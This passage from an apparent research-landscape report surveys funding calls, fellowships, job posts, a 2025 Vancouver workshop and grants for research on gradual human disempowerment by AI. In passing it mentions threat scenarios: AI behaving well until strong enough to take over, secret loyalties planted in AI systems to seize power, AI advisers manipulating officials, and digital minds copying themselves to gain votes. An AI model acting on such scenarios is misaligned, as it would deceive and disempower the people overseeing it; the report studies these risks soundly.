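Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, open until 1 February 2026, had a similar focus but did not require applicants to have a concrete idea. It offered seed funding, advice and practical help with setting up projects to people who wanted to reduce the risk of extreme power concentration or AI-enabled coups.

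The Foresight Institute's newer programme, the *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* (deadline 31 October 2026), uses language closer to gradual disempowerment and has an area called "Human Empowerment". Foresight wants evidence and tools that show when people should keep control of a decision and when they should leave it to AI. It thinks people should keep control where this improves results, where they have a right to it, or where giving it up is irreversible. It also wants to find cases where human oversight adds nothing, such as an official signing whatever the computer produces, because these can be mistaken for safeguards.

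This describes the problem in one office well, but gradual disempowerment is also about what happens when thousands of offices make the same choice. Foresight doesn't exclude that question, but its examples are about individual decisions.

Grants across the programme typically range from $30,000 to $100,000, with smaller amounts for Human Empowerment. Foresight strongly prefers people who will work in person at its sites. According to a listing by fundsforNGOs, a website for grant seekers, the sites are in Berlin and San Francisco and the programme's annual funding is about $3 million.

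The Cooperative AI Foundation, by contrast, moved towards larger grants and more technical work. In June 2026, its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announced a fund of up to $10 million for research on large numbers of AI agents that belong to different owners. The call covered test environments, the behaviour of agent networks, the systems through which agents identify and trust each other, and oversight. It suits research on how an economy of AI agents might go wrong, but offers little for research on what happens to the people outside that economy.

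### Money for the economics of AI

Economists could also apply elsewhere, though few of the other calls stated how much funding was available. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Promoting competition and supporting workers in an era of AI innovation* (November 2024) invited research on keeping markets competitive and sharing the gains from AI with workers. Its focus was on better jobs, while gradual disempowerment research is partly about what happens when hardly any jobs are left.

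We found no 2025 call for proposals on the economics of transformative AI that stated a sum. Economists were interested in the subject. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, includes "decision-making power" among nine grand challenges for the field, but it does not offer funding.

Funding for this work became available in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* invited work on how AI could help or harm people, especially the world's poor, including work to help emerging economies prepare for labour market disruption. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), a notice to the university's researchers, listed an expected sum of $10 million to $30 million and a closing date of 21 August. In June, OpenAI (2026) invited economists to work with its research team on empirical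 studies of AI's effects on workers, firms and institutions.

The largest sum came from another AI company, Anthropic. In *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (July 2026), it committed $200 million to outside research on preparing society for AI's economic effects. It planned to fund mostly projects of $5 million to $30 million, and none below $1 million. Only institutions could apply. The fund grew out of a programme of many small grants, which Anthropic had started a year earlier and found hard to manage at scale.

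Two of the suggested directions touch on gradual disempowerment. Anthropic wanted to compare taxes on profits, capital gains, computing power and automation, and proposed to judge them by their effects on jobs and households. That comparison would leave open whether a government funded by such taxes would still listen to its citizens. Anthropic also wanted long trials that pay people enough to live on without work, with civic participation among the outcomes measured. Such a trial could provide evidence on whether people stay politically active once they no longer earn a living. It could not show whether the state still needs them, because in any trial today the rest of the country is still working and paying tax.

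Anthropic has a commercial interest in which taxes governments choose, so economists may want to be careful about taking its money for that part. The fund is also so large that a funding total that included it would mostly consist of Anthropic's money for economics research.

### One proposal, three calls

An invented proposal shows how much the wording matters. In it, two political economists at a university ask for $300,000 over 18 months to measure how much influence people have over state budgets. For each of 20 countries, they would record how much revenue comes from wages and consumer spending, how far spending shifts after a change of government, and how often officials alter budget lines drafted by an AI system.

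Each measure is ambiguous by itself, so several are needed. For example, if officials in one ministry change 200 of 1,000 AI-drafted lines in 2027 and only 20 in 2032, they may have stopped using their own judgement, or the drafts may have improved. The first explanation becomes more likely if spending has also stopped responding to elections.

The Alignment Project would almost certainly have turned the economists down. The ministry's AI system does what officials ask, so the economists' study offers no way to restrain a dangerous system or design a safer one. They could instead have proposed a different study to test whether AI advisers manipulate officials.

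Open Philanthropy's governance call was worth applying to. The request comes to $200,000 a year, the bottom of the usual range for a first grant, and the applicants work at an established institution, which Open Philanthropy preferred. They could have applied under strategic analysis. The hard part would have been showing that a slow change in who influences budgets is relevant to a global catastrophe. They would have argued that a permanent loss of human control over states is a catastrophe even if nobody dies. Staff who had read *Gradual Disempowerment* might have accepted this, but others might have seen the project as a worthwhile study of public finance that another funder should support.

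Longview's call fits the economists' project best. Its area on political economy described governments that no longer depend on their citizens for revenue, and it invited data collection. The project's size and length are within the normal range. Longview capped university overheads at 10 per cent of direct costs, so about $27,000 of the $300,000 could go to the university. The economists would also have to study who gains when voters lose influence, perhaps by tracking how budgets respond to the companies that pay most of the tax. A finding that budgets no longer respond to anyone would be strong evidence of gradual disempowerment, but it would fall outside the subject of the grant.

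## Fellowships, career advice and job openings from 2025

A call for proposals mostly helps people who already have a project. Newcomers first have to hear of the subject, then find a supervisor or employer. By early April 2025, about two months after the paper came out, 80,000 Hours had published a profile of gradual disempowerment for job-seekers, written by Cody Fenwick.

### The 80,000 Hours profile

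In its profile, 80,000 Hours makes much the same case as the January 2025 paper but says more about which outcomes would be bad. It acknowledges that people might flourish in a society managed by benevolent AI systems, or might one day choose to leave the future to AI successors they consider worthy. It worries about a handover that nobody intended and few people would endorse, perhaps to systems with no conscious experience.

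80,000 Hours labels its profile of gradual disempowerment "exploratory". It is very uncertain about how likely the scenarios are and finds it unclear which interventions would be best. It also gives four reasons why a reader might prefer to work on another problem. If people avoid the other risks from AI, advanced AI may help them deal with disempowerment. Disempowerment may also be a problem without being an existential catastrophe, it may have no good solution, or the resulting future may be nearly as good as the alternatives.

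The problem may have no solution, which probably matters most to someone choosing a career, who could spend ten years on a real problem without reducing it. 80,000 Hours suggests starting with research in universities, think tanks or non-profits, and expects policy jobs to become important once people understand the problem better. Of the remedies it takes from the paper, a tax economist would know how to begin work on progressive taxes on AI revenue, but creating an AI delegate that represents people's interests and still competes with other AIs is an unsolved research problem.

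David Duvenaud made a similar point in an online discussion. He thought that research on "treacherous turns", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take over, was still underfunded, and called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline". He added that the two fields might need somewhat different skills, so perhaps few people have to choose between them. Douglas was more encouraging about small projects, and thought a bright, motivated undergraduate could do many of them. Both could be right, since a subject can have plenty of student projects before it has established methods or employers.

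The profile names four organisations where readers might do relevant research: ACS, Forethought, Coefficient Giving and the research non-profit Rethink Priorities. 80,000 Hours must have edited the list after the profile first appeared in April 2025, because Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy then. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its largest funder. ACS is the only one of the four known to have advertised a post with gradual disempowerment in its title.

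By June 2026, the 80,000 Hours site menu listed gradual disempowerment under "emerging priorities", alongside topics such as space governance and the moral status of digital minds. It listed extreme power concentration under "core problems", with power-seeking AI and engineered pandemics. Longview similarly issued a call on power concentration in which gradual disempowerment was peripheral.

### Projects and streams at MATS

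MATS places early-career researchers with experienced mentors. Its summer 2025 programme had 98 scholars and 57 mentors, according to MATS (2025). One project, Gideon Futerman's "Unplanned Handover", was clearly about gradual disempowerment. Futerman, whose mentor was David Krueger, asked how people could lose power permanently even if they could still shut down their AI systems.

An off switch is less useful as a defence against an AI takeover when using it would do too much damage. Suppose a port replaces its schedulers and customs clerks with AI, and ten years later the port authority dislikes how the system treats small importers. The authority can still switch the system off, but nobody remembers how to run the port by hand, and ships would go to a rival port within days. Futerman found the threat hardest to deal with under this kind of strong competition, but was also concerned about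 the versions that are easier to deal with.

He summarised the project in a July 2025 LessWrong post, *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, under the username GideonF. In it he thanked Duvenaud, Douglas and Kulveit as mentors, as well as Krueger, so four of the paper's six authors had helped a single fellow. He also presented a poster in August. The programme's other 97 scholars mostly studied how to test, monitor and interpret AI models, but a few worked on related subjects. Alex Kastner, for instance, wrote a scenario in which the head of an AI company gives its systems secret loyalties and later seizes power.

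By August 2026, MATS had a stream on the subject called *Civilizational Alignment*, meaning a research agenda with its own mentors and fellows. It lists Douglas and Duvenaud as mentors, based in London, with one or two hours of individual meetings a week. The title and suggested projects don't use the phrase "gradual disempowerment", but Duvenaud describes his work there as understanding how to keep states and institutions aligned with human interests after AGI, which is the same problem.

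One of the three projects Douglas and Duvenaud suggest concerns the pace of AI development and who can change it. Another would map possible good futures and the trade-offs between them, including whether a paternalistic system could prevent disasters while leaving people in control of local matters.

The third project is about who counts as a person. Douglas and Duvenaud want to know how the rules for deciding this would evolve and how people or AIs would exploit them. Suppose a country pays every registered person 20,000 a year and gives each of them a vote, and its courts then recognise some digital minds as persons. A digital mind could copy itself a thousand times in an afternoon and register every copy, and the copies would collect 20 million a year and cast a thousand votes. The legislature could require each person to have a body or a birth certificate, but then someone would find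 a cheap way to produce those. The minds that multiplied fastest under the rules would gain political weight whether or not they cared about anyone else.

Their ideal fellow is someone like the economists Robin Hanson or David Friedman, with both analytical tools and a wide knowledge of history. They don't state how many fellows they will take. MATS's autumn 2026 programme runs from 28 September to 4 December, so any fellows they have in it are just starting.

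Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who wrote about the intelligence curse, also have a MATS stream. Its research questions include how history can help predict which technologies concentrate power, and whether people end up with more influence if the "centaur period", when humans and AI work together, lasts longer before full automation. Drago's MATS biography describes his essays as about "economic gradual disempowerment". He also co-founded Workshop Labs, which built AI models aligned with their individual users to combat disempowerment. The company has since joined the AI company Thinking Machines, where Drago now works.

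MATS fellows normally work 40 hours a week for 10 to 12 weeks, and MATS provides funding, housing, meals and computing power. Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80 per cent of those who applied for one.

### A fellowship in Cape Town

The most explicit invitation to newcomers came in September 2025, when the University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* advertised 12 places on a three-month fellowship. The three named research areas were gradual disempowerment, safety among many AI agents, and AI tools for human cooperation, but fellows could also propose their own projects. They would receive $3,000 a month, accommodation and flights.

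AI Safety South Africa, a non-profit, ran the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship from January to April 2026, with funding and research guidance from the Cooperative AI Foundation. More than 1,000 people applied. The organisers estimated the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow in *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal on the crowdfunding website Manifund. Stipends made up 46 per cent of this, and the rest covered costs such as housing, research managers and travel.

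At the time of the appeal, the organisers had secured $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, enough for one fellow. The Cooperative AI Foundation had pledged $100,000 if the organisers raised a further $35,000, but they expected it to waive that condition. They counted six fellows as funded, which must include the pledge. They hoped for 12 to 15 fellows and ended up with 10, who would cost about $205,000 at the estimated rate.

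That counts as dedicated money, although judging by the known results, only a small part of it seems to have gone to work on gradual disempowerment. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes three projects. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built Habermolt, a tool for testing whether AI agents can find out what people think and represent them faithfully in a debate. It could help people keep a say in politics, or show them when an agent is misrepresenting them. The other two projects, on when AI agents should share private information and on cooperation between similar agents, were less related to gradual disempowerment. None of the eight mentors the foundation names was an author of the January 2025 paper.

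### Programmes that allowed the subject

Several other programmes would have accepted a project on gradual disempowerment but are not known to have had one. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches volunteers with mentors for three months of remote, part-time research. Mentees typically work 5 to 20 hours a week, according to SPAR's 2025 notice *Mentor*. SPAR offered 46 projects in AI safety, policy and strategy for spring 2025. In its call for spring 2026 mentors, it gave gradual disempowerment as an example of what it would accept. Mentors propose the projects, so listing the topic would have had no effect unless a mentor proposed a project on it.

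AI Safety Camp is also remote and part-time. The camp offered 27 public projects in its *11th edition* (January to April 2026) and expected each participant to work 10 hours a week. The closest known match to gradual disempowerment research was "Autostructures", in which Groundless, a group that ran three of the camp's tracks, invited people to design ways to integrate AI "without disempowering or killing us". The invitation covered engineering and culture in general.

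PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, is a fellowship programme that Nora Ammann built up. It seems well suited to gradual disempowerment research. For summer 2025, it invited applications from researchers in natural and social systems, mathematics, philosophy and engineering. For November 2026 to February 2027, it planned about 20 places in Cape Town, each with $3,000 a month plus accommodation, and listed political and economic theory among the relevant fields. PIBBSS did not mention gradual disempowerment in either call, but it did have a track on cooperative AI, which the Cooperative AI Foundation supported.

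The Future of Life Foundation, a sister organisation of the Future of Life Institute, paid much more. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025, to people building AI tools that help others understand complicated situations and coordinate. The foundation wanted to avoid "gradual or acute catastrophes" and a world in which people become increasingly irrelevant. Those aims are very close to the subject of gradual disempowerment, but the fellows were there to build tools. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site and so a weak source, lists 30 fellows. If that is right, stipends alone came to between $750,000 and $1.5 million, several times the cost of the Cape Town fellowship.

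A shortage of mentors may have limited what these programmes could offer. Sydney AI Safety listed gradual disempowerment among the risks its early 2026 fellowship was meant to address, but warned that mentors might be harder to find for some of those risks.

### Eight fellows and two permanent researchers

A fellowship adds little labour. A hypothetical programme with eight full-time fellows for three months would provide two full-time equivalents (FTEs) over a year. If the programme covered several subjects and only two fellows chose gradual disempowerment, the subject would get half an FTE. If those two worked 10 hours a week instead of 40, it would get an eighth of an FTE.

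An extension can add more research time than the original place. Suppose that all eight work on gradual disempowerment, five apply for a six-month extension and four get it. Those four extensions add two FTEs, which doubles the total. By the same arithmetic, Futerman's summer project came to about a quarter of an FTE, excluding any extension. The ten fellows in Cape Town made up 2.5 FTEs across all their subjects, at a cost of about $82,000 per FTE. That figure is near the bottom of the salary range ACS advertised, even though it includes housing and overheads.

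Two permanent researchers also make two FTEs, but they would get more done on a subject like this one. A fellow new to political economy may need several weeks to learn what others have written about rentier states, while the permanent researchers need to do this only once. They can also collect the same budget data every year and see whether it changes, whereas fellows leave after three months and may take jobs in another field. Mentoring eight fellows for an hour or two each takes 8 to 16 hours a week, up to two-fifths of a mentor's working week, and very few people are qualified to mentor on gradual disempowerment.

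Fellowships are still useful in a way that FTEs don't measure. They let people find out whether they are good at the work without a long commitment, and a few may stay in it for decades, but only if someone offers them a job.

### Google DeepMind's post-AGI vacancies

Outside the founding groups, no AI company, institute or university is known to have advertised a job in gradual disempowerment by name in 2025 or 2026. Google DeepMind came closest, advertising repeatedly for researchers in London to study what comes after AGI.

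In spring 2025, Google DeepMind advertised a job titled *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research*, which covered the path from AGI to superintelligence, machine consciousness and the effects of AGI on "the foundations of human society". The news site 404 Media pointed out in *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* that no leading laboratory had presented evidence that it was about to reach AGI. One copy of the advertisement came down on 25 April. A later version, which left out machine consciousness, came down on 2 October.

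The next version, which closed on 15 December, was much closer to gradual disempowerment. Google DeepMind now wanted a researcher to study the political, economic, social and cultural effects of AGI and develop ways to measure them. It accepted doctorates in subjects such as political science, sociology, philosophy and law. The researcher could study how a state's dependence on its citizens changes, but could equally spend all their time on how people form relationships with chatbots.

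In March 2026 Google DeepMind reused the same job title for a different role, studying the technical paths AI might take after AGI and what could speed it up or slow it down. It returned to the social questions in June with a separate post, *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research*. Applicants for that post needed two years of AI research and two years in a field such as law, economics or political institutions. Few people have both, which may make the post hard to fill.

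These five advertisements may represent fewer than five jobs, since a company can readvertise a post it failed to fill. The only sign that Google DeepMind hired anyone is a job-board notice marking the 2026 technical post as filled, and a job board might show the same notice when an advertisement expires. There is no similar sign of hiring for the posts on society, so they can't yet be counted as even one full-time equivalent.

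## The Vancouver workshop of July 2025

On 14 July 2025, David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with two others, held a one-day workshop in Vancouver called Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria. They wanted to discuss what society could look like after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. A post-AGI equilibrium is a state of society that would persist under competition between firms, states and AIs. For example, a country that supports its unemployed citizens generously has reached an equilibrium only if it can keep doing so while a rival spends the money on weapons instead.

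The Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research institute at the University of Toronto where Duvenaud holds a chair, supported the workshop but does not appear to have published how much it contributed. The institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes the participants as a "highly curated mix" of people from universities, industry, government, philanthropy and research organisations. Neither the institute nor the organisers seem to have published an attendance figure.

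The ICML conference, which had accepted the authors' paper, met in Vancouver the same week. The workshop was probably a side event, because its organisers ran their own admissions through an expression-of-interest form, which they advertised in *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*. However, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, by Rylan Schaeffer (2025), a participant, treated it as part of the conference.

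The workshop had two keynotes and eleven short talks. The recordings total 127 minutes, and the keynotes account for 52 of them. All but one of the short talks lasted between five and eight minutes, which left speakers little time to defend their arguments.

In their announcement, the organisers had asked whether giving each person a loyal AI would be enough to solve global coordination problems. They also asked whether agents would come to operate at ever-larger scales, an old interest of Kulveit's, and what evidence could show which way the world was heading. The opening keynote took up another of their questions, whether values that don't help anyone compete could survive under Malthusian conditions, in which populations grow until almost everyone lives near subsistence.

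### Whether good values can compete

Joe Carlsmith, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, called his keynote "Can Goodness Compete?". He gave a longer version in San Francisco the same month and published it as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025).

Carlsmith assumed that human workers can't compete in the long run because AI would eventually do almost every kind of work more efficiently, though some people expect a lasting demand for human priests and poets. Even if AIs did all the work after AGI, people's values might still determine what it was for. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, for example, the guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it and the children benefit. Carlsmith found this picture of the future alien and problematic in many ways, but he wanted to know whether good values would be safe even if it came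 true.

He also set aside the usual problem of alignment. Developers may have to spend extra time and money to make an AI pursue good aims, which researchers call an alignment tax. Even if developers eliminated this tax, good values could still be a handicap because they forbid things like lying and stealing. Carlsmith thought this was the cleanest way to describe what worries people about gradual disempowerment in a world that has solved alignment.

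He then separated two problems that he thought people often confuse. In an arms race, both countries build huge arsenals, although both would prefer smaller ones and more money for other things. They can escape if they can make binding promises, which is difficult, but everyone wants it to succeed. Carlsmith was fairly optimistic about problems of this kind, partly because better technology may make promises easier to check and enforce.

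He was more worried about rivals who don't want to stop. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had coined the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their competitors. For instance, someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness can gather resources in the same way as an AI that wants to fill it with paperclips, and the two differ only in what they eventually do with those resources.

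Carlsmith's counterexample was the "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust that reaches a new galaxy might burn all of it to arrive at the next one 1 per cent sooner. Even a paperclip maximiser would not do this, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips. Nobody could offer locusts a deal to prevent the waste, because they want the waste itself.

A small difference can decide the outcome if it lasts long enough. In an invented example, two societies start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other spends a little on looking after people and grows by 2.7 per cent. After a century the first has 57 per cent of their combined wealth, which the second could probably tolerate. After a thousand years it has about 95 per cent. The second society can't copy the first without abandoning the people it exists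 to look after. Carlsmith listed the need to protect frail biological humans among the ways the assumption could fail. He also listed persuasion, if bad values turn out to be easier to spread, and recklessness, if agents who never stop to reflect move faster.

The success of liberal democracies over the past century did not reassure him, because a hundred years is a short trial and nobody has tried most of the possible ways to organise a society.

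The obvious remedy is to limit competition, by forbidding anyone to create locust-like agents or by restricting military build-up, reproduction and the colonisation of space. Carlsmith found this frightening too, and compared it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. Whoever enforced such limits would need enormous power and foresight, and the result could be a totalitarian state, or a stagnant one in which nobody learns anything new. The limits might also fail, because any agent that starts to value power for its own sake gains a slight advantage, and this can happen within a society as well as between societies.

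Carlsmith also wondered whether a world of locusts would be as bleak as it sounds. Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and they would be conscious if every mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, though he didn't think anyone knew whether that was true. On balance, he concluded that the best futures would require restraining competition a good deal, at least against locusts, despite the dangers of doing so.

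Someone in the San Francisco audience pointed out that the strategy-stealing assumption could fail in either direction. That seems right, since an honest agent may find partners more easily than a ruthless one. Another questioner doubted that a theory of pure locusts would be much use, because the first ones will only be half-locusts. Carlsmith replied that competition would push half-locusts in the same direction, so the same remedies would apply. This makes the talk more relevant to gradual disempowerment, since a firm that keeps human staff it doesn't need is in much the same position as the society that grows by 2.7 per cent.

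### Parents and children

The other keynote speaker, former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, argued in "Flourishing in a Highly Unequal World" that future beings will differ enormously in intelligence and power. He thought people should therefore aim for healthy relationships between unequals, like the one between a parent and a child.

This is a different answer to the problem Carlsmith raised, because people wouldn't need to stay competitive if the stronger party cared about them. Someone in the audience asked where the love and care would come from. According to Schaeffer, Ngo replied that an earlier version of his vision had been an aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable agents counted. He was now trying to combine it with modern ideas of equality, which he described as new ground with a lot of work left to do.

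The analogy is attractive because parents look after small children who can do nothing for them in return. But parents evolved to love their children, the law punishes neglect, and children grow up. People living among much more capable AIs would permanently be the weaker party and would depend on the AIs' continued goodwill. Carlsmith doubted that competition alone would produce such goodwill. Competition may reward cooperation between agents who are useful to each other, he said, but it doesn't reward kindness to the weak.

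### Whether rival states must treat their citizens worse

Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, gave a talk on how technology has eroded welfare in the past, presenting joint work with the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In 2024, MacInnes and others had published "Anarchy as Architect", a paper on competition between states and the internal structure of states, in International Studies Quarterly.

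According to Schaeffer's notes, MacInnes started from the premises that a society's institutions affect how well its people live and how well the society competes with others. Competition therefore selects some institutions over others, and the survivors may be bad for people. MacInnes concluded that when competition is strong enough, a technology that looks harmless can make life worse by giving an advantage to institutions that limit welfare, even if nobody misuses it. Schaeffer couldn't decide whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The premises are hard to dispute, so whether the conclusion applies depends on how strong the competition is.

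In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, written before the workshop, Assadi cites historical evidence on both sides. He describes the spread of farming as a case of competition lowering welfare. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers had the numbers to win fights over territory. On the other side, he observes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which probably makes them less competitive, yet they have survived.

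Part of the explanation may be that technology now changes so quickly that competition has little time to eliminate institutions badly suited to one period before the next begins. If technological progress eventually levels off, as Assadi thinks it might, competition would have enough time to eliminate them.

Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, spoke directly after MacInnes and disagreed with him. Patell used evolutionary game theory, which models how successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones die out. He argued that if only two states compete, there is an equilibrium in which both preserve their citizens' welfare.

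An invented game shows how this could work. Each year, two states decide whether to keep spending on their citizens or to cut that spending and buy weapons. The illustrative numbers below, which don't come from either talk, show how well each government does in a year, with State A first.

| Illustration | State B keeps welfare | State B cuts welfare |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps welfare** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
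| **State A cuts welfare** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A government gets 1 point if the two states are militarily equal, 4 if it is ahead, and minus 2 if it is behind. It gets another 2 points for keeping its citizens well off, either because it cares about them or because it needs them.

If the states play only once, each does better by cutting welfare, whatever the other does. A government that cuts gets 4 points instead of 3 if its rival keeps welfare, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival cuts too. Both therefore cut and end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3, which is the kind of erosion MacInnes described.

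Suppose the rivalry has a 90 per cent chance each year of continuing for another, so that it lasts ten years on average. Each government keeps welfare until the other cuts it, then cuts its own permanently. A government that sticks to this can expect 30 points. One that cuts at the start can expect only 13, with 4 in the first year and 1 in each of the nine that follow on average. Neither government gains by cutting first, so both populations stay well off.

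This only shows that a good equilibrium can exist. If both governments have already cut welfare and expect each other to keep it low, neither gains by restoring it first, so the cuts can also persist. The bargain also fails if a single year's lead is enough to conquer the other state, because the victim cannot retaliate. A sudden advance in AI might provide such a lead.

More states make the bargain harder to keep. If each state has a 95 per cent chance of honouring it in a given year, the chance that all of them do is about 90 per cent with two states but only 36 per cent with twenty. Retaliation also becomes clumsier, since a state that arms itself against one cheat alarms the eighteen others too. Patell's result is therefore most encouraging for a world dominated by two AI superpowers. Assadi writes that a world government, or weapons technology that strongly favours defence, could also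 stop competition from deciding the future.

The 2 points for welfare matter most for gradual disempowerment. If AI does the work and the fighting, a government needs its citizens less and may care less about their welfare. Suppose their welfare is now worth only 0.2 points a year to it. Keeping the bargain earns 12 points on average, while cutting first still earns 13. The bargain collapses, even though there are still only two states and neither has become more aggressive. So Patell could be right about two states that value their citizens, but the citizens could still lose out once they are no longer useful.

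### Institutions, culture, wealth and state power

Several of the shorter talks dealt with the institutions around AI. Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute argued that researchers can't align AI systems without considering the institutions that develop and use them. He also thought that written instructions and preference rankings capture people's values poorly. For example, a ranking can show that someone prefers a promotion to a free weekend, but not whether they think they should prefer it.

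Kirthana Singh Khurana, a legal scholar at the University of British Columbia, proposed learning from corporations, which are also powerful and hard to keep in line with the public good. Someone in the audience suggested studying how companies drift from what their shareholders want, and what people have done to stop it. This seems one of the more practical ideas of the day, because company law has centuries of records. Its limitation is that regulators, directors and shareholders have so far all been people, and gradual disempowerment is partly about what happens when they aren't.

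Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation wanted to upgrade democratic institutions to withstand the pressures of AI. He suggested new ways for large groups to coordinate, and AI delegates that would act on people's behalf.

Two speakers addressed culture. Tianyi Alex Qiu of Peking University presented empirical work on "culture lock-in", in which language models influence what people write, and that writing in turn influences the models. If chatbots describe one way of raising children as normal, more parents may adopt it and write about it online, and the next chatbots will learn from what they wrote. A belief could become fixed this way without anyone arguing for it.

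Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, wanted to use the same loop. He proposed flooding the internet with examples of AI systems acting on sound values, so that future models would pick up these values from their training data. He compared this to giving children moral fables. Qiu's findings are a reason to be careful about the proposal, because whoever wrote the examples would also be influencing human culture.

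Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, which works on preparing society for economic disruption from AI, presented scenarios for where the wealth from AI might end up. According to Schaeffer's notes, the scenarios differ in whether AI assists human workers or replaces them, and in whether access to it is wide or restricted. The trust was working with the forecasting website Metaculus to estimate which scenario was most likely. Such forecasts could also help answer the organisers' question about evidence.

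Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford talked about AI and authoritarian government. He considered four features of AI systems politically dangerous: they take in huge amounts of data, nobody can see how they reach their conclusions, they decide without a human involved, and they act too fast for democratic oversight. He wanted to work out which capabilities strengthen states and which strengthen citizens. Stephen Casper, of MIT and the UK AI Security Institute, discussed how to reduce the dangers of highly capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, even after they have spread widely. Such models complicate Barez's question because they make a government monopoly on AI less likely but are also available to criminals.

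Beatrice Erkers of Existential Hope, a project that promotes positive visions of the future, came closest to describing a future to aim for, and offered two scenarios. In one, countries agree to limit autonomous AGI and use AI mainly as a tool. In the other, many groups develop technology in a decentralised way, so that no single actor gets too far ahead. Both are more hopeful than most of what other speakers described, but the tool scenario works by avoiding the situation the workshop was about.

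### Duvenaud's verdict

After the workshop, Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He didn't consider doom certain, but the best plan he could see was to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights would hold. That plan depends on both trustworthy AI and a state willing to enforce the rights of people it no longer needs.

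The talks support his view. Patell's equilibrium requires particular conditions, Ngo had a goal but no way to reach it, and Carlsmith's remedy could go badly wrong. One reader of Duvenaud's summary suggested that access to AI should depend on something other than money, but admitted that this would be hard to implement or even agree on.

Duvenaud had hoped the workshop would make more people realise there was no plan, but he worried that it might instead "make it seem like experts are calmly handling the situation". A programme of thirteen speakers from respectable institutions could easily give that impression to anyone who didn't watch the talks. But he also doubted that a conference about the lack of a plan would be productive or attract much attention, and he asked for advice on how to avoid both problems.

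He regretted not pressing the speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones. He thought that experts speculate too little, perhaps because speculation looks amateurish, and that definite claims would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the subject was. He did find the historical comparisons useful, because they make people think concretely about the future.

### What followed

The workshop's most visible result was further workshops. Casper, who spoke in Vancouver, co-wrote the invitation to the next one, held in San Diego in December 2025 (Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues' *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, 2025). This is the only new collaboration that can be traced to people meeting in Vancouver, and the co-authors may already have known each other. A third workshop, in May 2026, used the same name as the Vancouver one.

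Published research is harder to find. MacInnes's paper came out seven months before he spoke, so it did not result from the workshop. Patell has listed a paper on evolutionary game theory and the structure of states as work in progress, but GovAI's page on him still listed no publications in June 2026. Carlsmith posted his longer talk online with a transcript, and the organisers made the workshop's recordings public. A search found no grants attributed to the workshop.

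The Schwartz Reisman Institute's support is best classed as dedicated, because the organisers' stated purpose was to work out how to safeguard human interests once AI surpasses human abilities. No sum has been published, so the support can't be counted in a dollar total. At one day each, the 13 speakers and four organisers would account for only 17 working days, or about 0.08 FTE, excluding preparation. The rest of the audience would add to this, but nobody has reported its size.

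## Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $706,000 for ACS, Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague. That is more than three times the estimated cost of the Cape Town fellowship. The fund (SFF) also publishes details showing which evaluators wanted to fund the group and on what conditions.

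In 2025 SFF advised one donor, Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. Its grant figures are recommendations, and Tallinn may drop a grant that proves too difficult or slow to arrange.

### How the fund decides

SFF recruits a new panel of evaluators for each round. For each applicant they assess, evaluators state how valuable another dollar would be and how that value falls as the applicant gets more. For example, an evaluator might place a high value on a small group's first $100,000 because it would let the group keep its only economist, a lower value on the next $100,000, which might pay for a conference, and no value on anything beyond that.

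Software then simulates the spending. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described how this worked in an earlier round. The evaluators take turns, and on each turn the software gives money to the applicants whom the current evaluator values most. The evaluators discuss the results, change their numbers and run the simulation again. Tallinn rates the evaluators similarly, by stating how much he values letting each one allocate more of his money. He can also adjust the final amounts.

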